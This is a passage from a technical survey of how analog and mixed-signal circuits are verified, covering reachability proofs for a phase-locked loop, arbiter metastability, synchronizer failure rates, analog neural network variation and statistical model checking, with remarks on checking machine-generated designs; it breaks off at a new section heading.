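In 2011, Althoff, Rajhans and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of Phase-Locked Loops Using Reachability Analysis and Continuization*, proved that a model of a 27 GHz loop locks. The loop has an accurate 27 MHz reference signal and a voltage-controlled oscillator, whose frequency in MHz is

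f = 26,930 + 200v_i + 25v_p,

where v_i and v_p are control voltages in volts. A divider produces one cycle for every 1,000 cycles of the oscillator. A phase detector compares the divided signal with the reference once per cycle. If the reference is ahead, charge pumps add charge to the capacitors that hold the control voltages, which speeds the oscillator up. If the reference is behind, they remove charge. In lock, v_p is zero and v_i is 0.35 V, which gives exactly 27,000 MHz.

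Althoff and colleagues described the loop as a hybrid automaton, a model that switches between several modes, each with its own differential equations. Their model has five continuous variables (three capacitor voltages and two phases) and four modes. Normally both pumps are off. If the reference completes a cycle first, the model switches to a mode in which the pumps add charge until the divided signal catches up. The pumps for both directions are then active for 50 picoseconds before turning off. If the divided signal completes its cycle first, the pumps remove charge instead.

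The equations in each mode are linear, so the difficulty comes from the switching. The states in a set reach the switching point at different times, so part of the set is still in one mode when the rest is in the next. A standard tool has to work out which states have switched and enclose them in a new set, which takes computation time and adds states the loop can't reach. This loop switches thousands of times before it locks. Althoff and colleagues tried two existing tools, PHAVer and SpaceEx, and both failed.

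### Removing the switches

Althoff and colleagues solved the problem with a method they named "continuization", which replaces the switching with uncertainty in a single linear equation. The idea is easiest to see for v_i. Suppose the reference leads by a fraction φ of a cycle. One cycle lasts T = 37 nanoseconds, so the pump stays on for about φT and changes the voltage on its capacitor C_i by

Δv_i ≈ (I·T/C_i)·φ.

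With a current I of 10 µA and a capacitance of 25 pF, a lead of a tenth of a cycle raises v_i by about 1.5 mV. The on-time also depends slightly on the oscillator's frequency, and the current is uncertain. But the frequency and current both have known bounds, so the factor in front of φ lies in a known interval. The computer can therefore update the state once per cycle with an uncertain linear equation, without finding when the pump turned off. Further error terms account for when in the cycle the charge arrives.

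They represented the sets as zonotopes, which are shapes, such as squares, formed by adding line segments together. Zonotopes can tilt, so the computer can rotate one without enclosing it in a larger upright box. Multiplying a zonotope by a fixed matrix gives another zonotope, and the computing time for the necessary operations grows at most with the cube of the number of variables.

The proof shows that the phase error comes within 0.1 degrees of zero in a limited number of cycles and then stays there forever. No finite simulation could establish that it stays there forever. Althoff and colleagues drew a box around the set of locked states and continued the calculation until a later set lay entirely inside that box. Every state in the box therefore returns to it, and the same argument applies after each return.

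The proof for the phase-locked loop divided the possible starting phase errors into five ranges. The guaranteed locking time was between 1,652 and 2,039 reference cycles, or about 61 to 76 microseconds. Each range took between 42.9 and 55.0 seconds to compute on an ordinary processor. Following the whole set of possible states through one cycle took 27 milliseconds, only slightly longer than the 24 milliseconds needed to simulate a single state in the same software, although a faster simulator needed only 2 milliseconds.

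For the largest starting errors, the set took 1,845 cycles to reach the final box, while the slowest of 30 random simulations took 1,271. Some of the difference may come from enclosures that are larger than necessary, and some from slower cases that the 30 simulations missed.

The model makes several assumptions that a real loop might violate:

- **Component values.** The pump currents may vary by 1 percent, but the resistors, the capacitors and the oscillator's response to its control voltages are exact. Real on-chip resistors and capacitors can vary by 15 percent or more.
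- **Starting voltages.** An initialization circuit must set v_i between 0.34 and 0.36 V and v_p within 10 mV of zero. The oscillator then starts within about 0.01 percent of the correct frequency. The proof does not cover a failure of this circuit.
- **Voltage limits.** The charge pumps in the model never saturate, so some of the computed voltages reach 10 V, far more than a 32-nanometer chip could produce.
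- **The oscillator.** The model's oscillator always runs, so the proof cannot detect the first failure on Jones's list. That needs a start-up proof like Yan and Greenstreet's.

The model also has no noise, so the proof rules out dithering caused by the loop's own switching but not dithering caused by random fluctuations. Yan and Greenstreet also note that a real loop half a cycle out of phase can correct itself by speeding up or slowing down, and that from some states in between it can take arbitrarily long to do either. The proof still gives a maximum locking time because the model's phase detector switches instantly between the two. They consider this reasonable for many designs, but a real detector with a dead spot at the switching point could prevent the loop from locking.

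Althoff and colleagues suggest making the parameter ranges wide enough for the model to include every behavior of the transistor circuit. They acknowledge that the available methods for comparing the model with the circuit could not yet guarantee this.

### Circuits at the transistor level

Working directly with transistors avoids a separate model for each block but makes reachability analysis much harder. A common simplification gives each transistor three operating regions with different equations, so each added transistor triples the number of region combinations. A four-transistor NOR gate has 81 combinations, and the Rambus oscillator would have about 43 million, though a circuit can't reach all of them.

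*Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2018) avoids this growth with a single smooth equation that covers all three regions, but the resulting model contains hundreds of logarithms and exponentials. The paper's tool simulates the circuit from one starting state and computes a rate γ such that two states that start δ apart are at most δe^(γt) apart at time t. It then widens the simulated path by this amount to enclose the paths from all nearby starting states. If γ is negative, the enclosure shrinks with time. If the result is inconclusive, the tool repeats the analysis with smaller starting sets.

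The tool took about 20 seconds to prove that the output of an inverter stayed below a voltage limit. A NOR gate took about 17 minutes, and a six-transistor OR gate took 35 to 38 minutes. Each proof covers a range of starting voltages but only one input waveform. Treating the input as another uncertain variable made the enclosures too large to be useful. Fan and colleagues also tried three other tools, which could handle at most the simplest of these circuits. When they studied an OR gate with its output connected back to one input, nearby states separated so quickly during metastability that the enclosure grew to several thousand volts.

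Researchers at Goethe University Frankfurt have handled larger circuits by simplifying them first. *Automatic Abstraction of Analog Circuits to Hybrid Automata* (Tarraf and Hedrich, 2018) shows how to extract a hybrid automaton from a netlist. Their software samples the circuit's possible states, makes a linear approximation at each one and groups samples with similar eigenvalues. Each connected group becomes a mode with linear equations. One low-pass filter needed three modes, one for normal operation and two for an output at its upper or lower limit. Their examples had at most eight transistors. Tarraf and Hedrich put the limit of reachability tools at about 20 state variables, even when the equations in each mode are linear.

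By 2024, Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich could extract automata from circuits with up to 97 transistors, as they report in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using State Space-Based Model Order Reduction*. The largest circuit, a buffer, also had 4,030 passive elements, many of them parasitics. They reduced its 882 variables to four by finding a smaller set of equations with nearly the same frequency response.

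This automation would suit an output gate, because nobody would have to write a new model for each machine-generated netlist. But a proof about the automaton applies to the circuit only if the automaton includes all of the circuit's behavior. Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich measured the errors of their reduced models but did not prove a bound on them, and their method could miss unusual behavior between two sampled states. For the buffer, the relative error was about 30 percent in the intended operating region and almost 100 percent outside it. They demonstrated reachability analysis on a much smaller circuit, an 11-transistor low-pass filter with negligible measured error, and proved that the model's output would not fall to −2 V after a large input step.

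## The arbiter and metastability

An arbiter is a small circuit that decides which of two requests came first. Suppose two processors with separate clocks share a memory, and each has a request wire and a grant wire connected to an arbiter. A processor raises its request, waits for the grant, uses the memory and lowers its request. The arbiter then lowers the grant. The arbiter must never grant both requests at once, or the processors could corrupt each other's data. Ideally, it would also decide within a fixed time.

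No circuit can meet both requirements for every pair of requests, so an attempt to prove that an arbiter always decides in time fails because the statement is false. The ring oscillator proof, by contrast, failed for some circuits that do work, probably because the enclosures were too loose.

### Why some decisions take too long

A typical arbiter contains a latch, which is a pair of inverting gates that each drive the other's input. The latch has two stable states, one for each possible winner, and a metastable state balanced between them.

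Let Δ be the time by which the first processor's request leads the second's. Let d be the difference between the latch's two output voltages at the deadline, with d = +1 V if the first processor has won and d = −1 V if the second has. The clocks are independent, so Δ can take any value between, say, −100 and +100 picoseconds. The circuit's voltages vary continuously with the timing of its inputs, so d is a continuous function of Δ. It equals −1 V at one end of the range and +1 V at the other, so it must be zero somewhere in between. For a small range of Δ around that point, d is too close to zero to count as a decision. A later deadline narrows this small range but never removes it.

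The set of possible timings is connected, meaning it is in one piece. A continuous function cannot map a connected set onto two separate outcomes.

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) applies the same argument to the fable of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. If the ass's later position depends continuously on its starting position, then from some starting positions it stays between the bales long enough to starve. *General theory of metastable operation* (Marino, 1981) had already given a general treatment for digital circuits whose inputs can arrive at any time. Critics objected that the proof relied on unrealistic input waveforms, but *On the Unavoidability of Metastable Behavior in Digital Systems* (Kleeman and Cantoni) showed that the result also holds for the kinds of input found in practical circuits.

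The argument depends on continuity, which *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) derives from differential equations instead of assuming. If the components have finite gain, two states that start a distance δ apart are at most δe^(Lt) apart after time t, where L is a constant of the circuit. Two almost identical timings therefore cannot lead to opposite decisions until e^(Lt) has grown large enough. For requests ε seconds apart, even the best possible arbiter needs a time that grows as ln(1/ε).

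Lamport argues that adding a detector to take some default action when the arbiter can't decide, as people often suggest, only moves the problem, because the detector must then decide whether the arbiter is undecided. In Branicky's terms, a third outcome labeled "I don't know" is still separate from the other two, so the same argument applies.

Ordinary clocked logic avoids the problem because its signals change only when no register is reading them, so the set of possible inputs is no longer connected.

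### What an arbiter can guarantee

A perfect arbiter is impossible even without a deadline. *Newtonian Arbiters Cannot be Proven Correct* (Mendler and Stroup, 1993) considers an arbiter that may take any amount of time but must eventually grant one of any requests that persist. It must hold each grant until the processor lowers its request.

The proof treats each pair of request times as a point in a square. One region contains the points for which the first processor eventually gets a grant, and another contains those for which the second does. Every point lies in at least one region, because the arbiter always grants at least one request. Neither region is empty, because a request that arrives early enough is always granted. By continuity, both regions are open, meaning that a small enough change in timing never takes a point out of its region. But a square is connected, so two non-empty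 open regions can cover it only if they overlap. In the overlap, both processors get a grant, and since the arbiter can't withdraw either one, both are eventually active together.

An arbiter that never grants both requests must leave some requests waiting forever. *Proving Newtonian Arbiters Correct, almost surely* (Mitchell, 1996) lists the available compromises: restrict when requests can arrive, give up mutual exclusion, or accept that the arbiter might hang. Designers usually choose the last. In the design Kinniment (2009) describes, a filter after the latch holds back both grants until the latch has resolved. The delay has no upper limit, but on average it should be only slightly longer than normal.

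*Verifying an Arbiter Circuit* (Yan and Greenstreet, 2008) models an arbiter with nonlinear differential equations. It describes the allowed signals with a "Brockett annulus", a ring-shaped region on a plot of a signal's voltage against its rate of change. The hole in the ring excludes signals that pause halfway between 0 and 1. Reachability analysis showed that the arbiter never grants both requests and follows the request-and-grant protocol. The arbiter also answers an uncontested request within a bounded time and issues grants fairly.

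For contested requests, the strongest possible result is that the arbiter hangs forever with probability zero. Mitchell proved this for a simplified arbiter by showing that the trapped states have a lower dimension than the full set of states, as a surface does in a solid. The result holds under stated conditions even if the inputs vary while the arbiter is undecided. Other researchers proved a similar "almost surely" result for a common arbiter circuit, and Yan and Greenstreet later used the same idea for the ring oscillator.

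An arbiter can have a nonzero probability of missing a deadline even if its probability of hanging forever is zero. It hangs forever only at a single balance point in the range of timings, but it misses the deadline anywhere in a small interval around that point.

A formal check on machine-generated arbiters would need to cover several of these properties together. Mendler and Stroup point out that a circuit with both grant wires tied to 0 satisfies every requirement except granting requests. A check for mutual exclusion alone would accept that circuit. A circuit that simply wires each request to its grant satisfies every requirement except mutual exclusion.

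### How often a synchronizer fails

When a signal arrives from outside a clocked circuit, a synchronizer has to determine whether it changed before or after a clock edge. The circuit can't always wait, so the synchronizer must settle by the time the next stage reads its output. It will sometimes settle too late, so it is useful to know how often this happens.

The latch equations give the answer. As in the ring oscillator, suppose that near balance each inverting gate delivers a current of −g·v_in − h·v_out to a node with capacitance C. For two gates that drive each other, the voltage difference d obeys

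C·dd/dt = (g − h)·d, so d(t) = d₀e^(t/τ) with τ = C/(g − h).

The next stage can read the output once d reaches some voltage V. The synchronizer fails if d has not reached V after time t, which happens when the initial difference d₀ is smaller in magnitude than Ve^(−t/τ). Close to balance, d₀ is proportional to how far the input's timing is from the critical moment. The range of timings that cause a failure therefore shrinks exponentially with t, and its width is T_w·e^(−t/τ), where T_w is a constant of the circuit.

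If the clock has frequency f_c, there are f_c of these windows per second. An input change at a random time therefore falls into one with probability T_w·f_c·e^(−t/τ). With f_d input changes per second, the failure rate is f_d times this probability, and its inverse is the mean time between failures:

MTBF = e^(t/τ)/(T_w·f_c·f_d).

With τ = T_w = 20 picoseconds, a 1 GHz clock and 100 million input changes per second, the denominator is 2 million per second. Allowing 0.5 nanoseconds for the decision gives e²⁵/2,000,000 seconds, or about 10 hours. Allowing 1 nanosecond gives e⁵⁰/2,000,000 seconds, or about 80 million years. Designers can therefore tolerate metastability even though they can't eliminate it. Lamport notes that a computer can wait a few more instructions before acting on an external signal, which makes this kind of failure much rarer than other kinds.

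The result is very sensitive to τ, though. If τ rises from 20 to 24 picoseconds, the 80 million years fall to about 20,000, and the 10 hours to about 9 minutes. The constants depend on temperature and supply voltage, according to the University of Washington lecture slide *Calculating probability of failure*, which gives typical values of 1.5 nanoseconds for τ and 0.4 seconds for the constant called T_w here. A real timing window can't be much longer than a clock period, so T_w is better understood as a fitted constant that also accounts for delays before the exponential growth begins.

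According to the slide, the failure rates of all the synchronizers in a system add up. If one synchronizer fails on average once every 80 million years, a million chips with a thousand synchronizers each will have about one failure a month in total. For safety-critical products, *Variability in Multistage Synchronizers* (2014) calculates the probability that an entire production run will never have such a failure, taking manufacturing variation into account.

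### Why simulation misses the failures

In the 0.5-nanosecond example, a randomly timed input change has about a one in 3.6 trillion chance of causing a failure. If each simulation took a millisecond, an engineer would wait more than a century on average to see one. With 1 nanosecond allowed, the average wait would be about 72 billion times longer.

An engineer could instead start the simulation close to the balance point. But if the latch has to reach half a volt, missing the 1-nanosecond deadline requires an initial difference of about 10⁻²² V. Double-precision numbers near half a volt are about 10⁻¹⁶ V apart, so a simulator that stores the two node voltages can't represent such a small difference between them. Numerical errors also grow like any other difference. A one-microvolt error reaches half a volt in about 260 picoseconds, so the simulated latch settles before the modeled circuit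 would. Engineers therefore use simulation to measure τ and T_w, then calculate the failure rate from the formula.

Laboratory tests have the same weakness. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (2011) describes a spacecraft that worked in tests for a year without a glitch and then failed shortly before launch. A synchronizer failure had put its logic into an inconsistent state that turned on too many units at once, and the overload destroyed the power supply.

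### Whether noise solves the problem

Tiny vibrations always knock a ball off a knife edge, and electrical noise might seem to push a latch out of metastability in the same way. Branicky similarly questions whether proofs that an arbiter can hang forever matter in practice, since real devices are noisy.

Noise rules out a permanent hang in practice, but it doesn't make missed deadlines rarer. If each node of the latch has a capacitance of 1 femtofarad, the kT/C formula gives a noise voltage of about 2 mV. To miss the 0.5-nanosecond deadline, the latch has to start within about 7 trillionths of a volt of balance. The noise is far larger than that, so it largely determines which input changes cause failures. But it moves some cases toward the balance point and others away from it. If the initial voltage differences are spread evenly over a range much wider than the noise, adding noise leaves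 them evenly spread near the balance point, and the failure rate stays the same.

Lamport makes this argument in words. *Macromodular Computer Design, Part 1, Volume 4*, a report on the synchronizer "glitch" problem, uses a mechanical analogy to reach a similar conclusion. The tutorial slides *Synchronizers and Arbiters* (2008) credit Couranz and Wann with showing in 1975 that Gaussian noise does not change the probability of escaping from metastability.

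The slides also cover a "malicious" input that always arrives at the critical moment. Noise helps by spreading the initial differences over a few millivolts, but with the values above, each input change would still be about 10,000 times as likely to cause a failure as a randomly timed one. The mean time between failures would fall from 10 hours to about 4 seconds. An output gate that relied on the formula would therefore also have to check that nothing in the design ties the input's timing to the clock's.

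### Checking machine-generated designs

These limits follow from continuity, so they apply equally to human engineers and AI systems. If a program proposes an arbiter with a proof that it always decides by a deadline, the proof must restrict the inputs or use a model that leaves out the continuous behavior.

It is easy to prove by accident that an arbiter is perfect. Mendler and Stroup give a finite-state machine that satisfies all their requirements for a perfect arbiter, which it can do because its voltages and time steps are discrete. Branicky notes that some models that combine discrete and continuous variables also allow perfect arbiters. The phase-locked loop model of Althoff and colleagues uses a similar idealization, a phase detector that switches instantly. Mendler and Stroup also warn that if a library of verified components assumes both that an arbiter is perfect and that it behaves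 continuously, the assumptions contradict each other and a prover can derive any statement from them.

A program can still make a more basic check on a digital netlist by tracing every path between clock domains and reporting any that does not pass through a synchronizer. A clock domain is the set of registers driven by the same clock. The netlist has a finite list of connections, so the check has a definite answer. Applied EE, an engineering notebook, recommends running such tools and putting a two-stage synchronizer on every signal that crosses between domains.

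The check can find a missing synchronizer, but it can't show that the existing ones have enough time to settle. According to *Metastability and Synchronizers*, the spacecraft had a "supposedly good" synchronizer, so a check for missing ones might well have passed the design. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* (2026) advises engineers to choose a synchronizer by its probability of failure, which depends on measured values of τ and T_w.

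## An analog neural network under manufacturing variation

A synchronizer's failure rate can be calculated from a short formula and two measured constants. Most analog circuits have no such formula, so engineers estimate their failure rates by simulating random samples. In their 2026 study of analog neural networks, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues ran such simulations and also attempted proofs for the same circuits, so the two methods can be compared.

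A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An analog circuit can do this with few transistors and very little power, but manufacturing variation changes its weights.

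### The neuron circuit

The circuit represents numbers as currents and adds them by joining wires, using Kirchhoff's current law. The sum enters a current mirror, a group of transistors with a shared gate voltage. Each output transistor copies the current in the input transistor, scaled by the ratio of their sizes. The input transistor blocks negative currents, which gives the ReLU function.

*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations* (Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, 2025) describes the weights in more detail. Five output transistors have relative sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and five stored bits switch them on or off. A weight of 0.75 uses the transistors of sizes 1/2 and 1/4, so a sum of 80 nA gives an output of 60 nA. A sixth bit reverses the current for negative weights, giving 64 settings from about −2 to 2.

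The transistors operate below their threshold voltage to save power, and in this range their current depends exponentially on that voltage. A 10 mV difference between the thresholds of two otherwise identical transistors typically makes their currents differ by about a third. A shift that affects both transistors equally does less harm, because much of it cancels in the current mirror.

### Reducing fifty parameters to three

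The transistor model has more than 50 parameters that affect the neuron. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues simulated the neuron with random parameter values and calculated how much each parameter contributed to the variance of the output current. Two parameters, φ₁ and φ₂, dominated. Both influence the threshold voltage of the n-type transistors. For each of the 64 weight settings, the researchers then fitted a cubic polynomial to the simulated weight:

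w = Σ aₗₘ φ₁ˡ φ₂ᵐ + φ₃, with l + m ≤ 3.

The polynomial has ten coefficients aₗₘ. The error term φ₃ stands for the effect of all the other parameters. Separate polynomials describe the small output that remains when a neuron's input is negative.

Process variation is global, so every neuron on a chip shares the same φ₁ and φ₂. A network that might contain 100,000 transistors therefore has only three uncertain quantities. The polynomials took 12 minutes of simulation to fit and can be reused for any network built from the same neuron.

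### Carrying a set through the layers

Here, reachability analysis follows a set of signals through the layers of the network, whereas in the oscillator and phase-locked loop proofs it followed a set of states through time. The input is a single example, such as one image, but because the weights are uncertain, the first layer outputs a set of possible signals, which becomes the input to the second layer.

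The computer has to keep track of how the uncertain weights depend on each other. Suppose a signal passes through two weights, 1 + 0.1α and 1 − 0.1α, where α is a process parameter rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 − 0.01α², which always lies between 0.99 and 1. If the computer treated the weights as two independent numbers between 0.9 and 1.1, it would have to allow for any product from 0.81 to 1.21.

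A polynomial zonotope preserves this dependence. An ordinary zonotope contains all points of the form c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where c and the g's are fixed vectors and each β ranges from −1 to 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows terms such as α₁²α₂g, in which powers and products of shared factors multiply a vector. The product of two polynomials is another polynomial, so multiplying signals by weights need not add excess to the set.

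The ReLU function can add excess. If a neuron's possible inputs are all positive, the set passes through unchanged. If they range from −1 to 1, the computer has to approximate the bend at zero. For example, the line 0.5x + 0.25 is never more than 0.25 from the true function in this range, so the computer can use the line and widen the set by 0.25 in each direction.

At the last layer, the computer checks whether the correct class has the highest output everywhere in the set. If so, no values of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ within their ranges can change the answer. In one example, polynomial zonotopes were tight enough to prove this, while ordinary zonotopes with a linear model of the weights were not.

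### Results

Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues tested four small networks. One classifies breast tumors from 30 measurements, and another identifies iris species from four measurements. The other two recognize handwritten digits in images from the MNIST dataset, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. One of the digit networks is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filter across the whole image.

| Network | 1,000 simulations | Set computation | Samples inside the set |
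|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5,480 s | 9.50 s | 99.08% |
| Iris | 866 s | 1.15 s | 98.01% |
| MNIST | 29,593 s | 1.77 s | 97.77% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 84,409 s | 3.37 s | 99.51% |

For one input to the convolutional network, the simulations took more than 23 hours on a 32-core workstation, about 25,000 times as long as the set computation took on a home computer. Even with all 12 minutes of fitting added to the time for that input, the set computation was more than 100 times faster.

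Speed is useful only if the sets are tight enough to prove something. The next table gives each network's accuracy without variation and its verified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs for which the network is proved to answer correctly under all variation within the given range, measured in standard deviations (σ) of the process parameters.

| Network | No variation | 1σ | 2σ | 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
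| Breast cancer | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| MNIST | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

At 3σ, the method proves that the breast-cancer network classifies correctly for only 27 of its 100 test inputs. For the other correctly classified inputs, there may be real chips that give the wrong answer, or the sets may be too large for a proof. The method can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't produce parameter values at which the circuit fails. A failed simulation does produce such values, and an engineer can use them to find the fault.

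Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues infer from the 2σ results that about 95 percent of circuits could be used in production. That figure seems slightly too high. A normally distributed parameter is within 2σ of its mean 95 percent of the time, but two independent parameters are both within 2σ only 91 percent of the time.

### What the proof covers

The proof is about the fitted polynomials, and nothing guarantees that these polynomials and their error term contain the behavior of the transistor circuit. The sampling results suggest that they don't quite. For the fully connected MNIST network, 2.2 percent of samples fell outside the sets. The 3σ limits on φ₁ and φ₂ can explain at most about 0.5 percent, because a normally distributed parameter falls outside 3σ only 0.27 percent of the time. Most of these samples probably had φ₁ and φ₂ within range but differed from the polynomial by more than the error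 term allowed. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues instead say that enclosing around 99 percent of samples is to be expected from a 3σ range.

Zhang, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2013), in *From Statistical Model Checking to Statistical Model Inference*, show how to test the error term. They also fit a polynomial to simulations, but then draw new random samples and widen an error interval whenever the circuit's behavior falls outside it. They stop after a long run of samples with no misses, which is 89 samples at a typical setting. An interval covering only 95 percent of cases would have no misses in 89 samples about 1 percent of the time. For a three-stage ring oscillator, this method gave an interval of −19 to +23 MHz around the polynomial, enough to conclude that the frequency stays within 50 MHz of 3.85 GHz. This conclusion is weaker than a proof because it holds with high confidence for a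 stated share of manufactured circuits, but it is about the simulated transistor circuit.

Each neural network proof applies to one test input and gives no assurance about a slightly different image. The polynomials have no variables for temperature or supply voltage, and the study leaves mismatch and noise to future work.

Omitting mismatch is a serious limitation for a circuit built from current mirrors, which rely on transistors being alike. The earlier study by Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues covers mismatch in the same kind of neuron, but without process variation. It multiplies each neuron's output by its own uncertain factor, because mismatch differs from one neuron to the next. For an MNIST network, the set computation took less than a second, while simulation took 45 hours.

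Independent errors also make the sets looser. When the researchers limited each neuron's error to 1σ, a range that should contain about 68 percent of cases, the output sets contained 88 to 94 percent of the simulated samples. This is probably because the sets include cases where every neuron errs in the worst direction at once, while in a real chip many of the errors cancel. A proof that covered both kinds of variation would have larger sets than those in either study, and the 3σ results for process variation alone are already poor.

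### How many samples are enough

Sampling avoids the fitted polynomials because each simulation can use the full transistor model and vary process, mismatch and temperature at once. However, a limited number of samples may miss rare failures.

If a circuit fails in a fraction p of cases, n independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This drops to 5 percent when np is about 3, so after n samples without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

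A thousand runs without a failure thus support a failure rate below 0.3 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million runs. At a minute each, those runs would take 5.7 years on one processor, or about two days on a thousand. The convolutional network took 84 seconds per run, so it would need eight processor-years for each input.

The number of uncertain parameters does not appear in the formula, so a thousand samples give the same confidence whether the circuit has two parameters or a thousand. Reachability analysis, by contrast, usually becomes much harder as the number of parameters grows. But the rule requires the samples to be independent and to follow the same distribution as the manufactured chips.

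### Estimating rare failures

Some circuits must be extremely reliable because a chip contains so many copies of them. One example is the SRAM cell, a six-transistor circuit that stores one bit in on-chip memory. If each cell fails with probability P, all N cells in a memory work with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. *OpenYield* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates that P must be about one in ten million for 90 percent of one-megabit memories to work. Measuring such a rate to within about 10 percent takes around 100 failures, and so a billion simulations. At 5.25 seconds each, as in a recent benchmark, these would take 166 years on one processor.

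Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations by choosing parameter values at which failures are common and then correcting for that choice. Let p(x) be the real probability density of the parameters x, and q(x) the density from which the samples are drawn. Xing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HOLMES*, give the standard estimate of the failure rate from N samples:

P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

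where I is 1 if the circuit fails and 0 if it passes. Each failure counts less the more the sampling favored it.

Suppose a cell fails when a single normally distributed parameter is more than 5σ above its mean, which happens about 2.9 times in ten million. Plain sampling would need about 350 million simulations to estimate this rate with a standard error of 10 percent. If the engineer instead draws samples from a normal distribution centered at 5σ, half of them fail. A failure at exactly 5σ then counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure. About 570 simulations give the same precision.

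The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the same cell also fails when the parameter is more than 4.8σ below its mean. The true failure rate is then almost four times as high, but samples centered at +5σ will practically never reach the second region. The estimate will settle at a value that is too low, and taking more samples will make it look more precise without correcting it.

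With hundreds of parameters, even finding one failure region is difficult. Xing and colleagues tested several methods on memory circuits with 108 to 1,152 parameters and observed what they call "false convergence". One method met its stopping criterion because its successive estimates agreed, but the failure rate it settled on was nearly 800 times too low.

Their own method uses a pre-trained neural network to predict where failures are likely, but still draws some samples from the original distribution in case failures occur elsewhere. Its estimates were within 5.9 percent of those from plain sampling and took 8 to 59 times fewer simulations. However, the method assumes a single dominant failure region, and the tests used failure rates between 0.26 and 3.6 percent, which are high enough for plain sampling to provide a reference. At a failure rate of one in ten million, there is usually no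 reference, so a false convergence would be hard to notice.

Importance sampling also makes the result depend heavily on the assumed distribution far from its mean, where factories have few measurements. If the spread of the parameter in the example is 5 percent larger than assumed, the rate of failures above +5σ more than triples. Errors in the circuit model can matter even more. Shen and colleagues reviewed 45 papers on SRAM failure rates and found that over 85 percent used greatly oversimplified circuits. In their own simulations, leaving out parasitics made a cell's read time appear 18.7 times shorter.

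### Statistical model checking

An engineer often needs to know only whether the failure rate is acceptable, not its exact value. Statistical model checking tests this by simulating random cases, checking each against a precisely stated property, and stopping once the evidence is strong enough.

Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe the usual sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The engineer chooses a pass rate p₀ that is good enough and a lower rate p₁ that is unacceptable. For rates in between, either answer will do. After each simulation, the computer updates the ratio

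R = (p₁/p₀)^passes × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^failures,

which measures how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results than the good one. A large R leads to rejection and a small R to acceptance. If the engineer wants each kind of error to have a probability of about 1 percent, the limits are 99 and 1/99.

With p₀ = 99 percent and p₁ = 97 percent, each pass multiplies R by 0.98 and each failure multiplies it by 3. The test accepts a circuit after 226 passes without a failure, and each failure adds about 54 to the passes required. It rejects a circuit that fails five times in the first few runs. The test therefore decides clear cases quickly, but confirming a very low failure rate still takes millions of runs.

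In *Analog Circuit Verification by Statistical Model Checking* (2011), Wang, Komuravelli and colleagues applied a Bayesian version of the test to SPICE simulations of an amplifier. They required each of six specifications to hold with at least 95 percent probability. Four specifications passed after 77 simulations each. The gain specification passed after 239, and the offset voltage specification failed after 31. When they lowered the required probability to 80 percent, close to the offset voltage's true pass rate, testing that specification took 9,933 simulations.

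Wang and colleagues bound the probability of a wrong answer at one in a thousand, but this is an average over all unacceptable circuits, with every pass rate treated as equally likely beforehand. Most of those circuits fail often and are easy to catch. At a required pass rate of 99.9 percent, the test accepted specifications after 693 passes in a row. A circuit with a true pass rate of 99.8 percent has a 25 percent chance of doing that, even though it fails twice as often as allowed. Wald's test instead limits the error for every circuit with a pass rate at or below p₁.

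### The delta-sigma modulator

Edmund Clarke, Alexandre Donzé and Axel Legay used statistical model checking on a delta-sigma modulator, a circuit that researchers had already studied with reachability analysis. A delta-sigma modulator converts an analog signal into a stream of digital values. The simplest kind keeps a running total of the difference between its input and its output, and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total, so the average output follows the input. For an input of 0.25, five of every eight outputs are +1.

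This modulator was third-order, with three such totals linked together. These can grow until the circuit saturates, which may spoil the conversion. The reachability analysis was meant to prove that the totals stay within limits for every input signal in a given range. According to Legay and Delahaye, this took hours for signals of up to 31 samples, while the statistical method handled signals of 24,000 samples in seconds. The statistical method could also compare the frequency content of the input and output, which showed that saturation does not always spoil the conversion.

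Reachability analysis covers every signal in the range, including the worst one, but 31 samples are too few to show much about long-term stability. The statistical method covers much longer signals, but it only estimates how often randomly chosen ones saturate the modulator. An input sequence that always saturates it could be so unlikely that random sampling never produces it.

Legay and Delahaye explain that the method works only if everything uncertain has a probability distribution. Someone must therefore assign probabilities to the input signals, and an attacker who can choose the input need not follow them. The basic test also works only for properties that a finite simulation can settle, so it could not show that a phase-locked loop stays locked forever, which Althoff and colleagues proved for their model.

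A passing result means that the simulated circuit probably meets its specification at least as often as required, under the assumed distribution. The stated error probability applies to each test, so the chance of accepting a bad design grows with the number of designs an output gate tests. If a program submits 100 unacceptable circuits to a test that wrongly accepts 1 percent of them, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. Repeated submission doesn't help against a sound proof checker, because a false statement about the model has no valid proof.

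## A mixed-signal block checked with a model in place of its analog part

Engineers usually check the digital logic of a mixed-signal chip by replacing each analog block with a behavioral model. If the model is also digital logic, ordinary formal tools can prove properties of the combined design. In *Analogous Alignments*, Mohanty and Gadde (2024) did this for a memory block at the chipmaker Infineon.

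### The block and its properties

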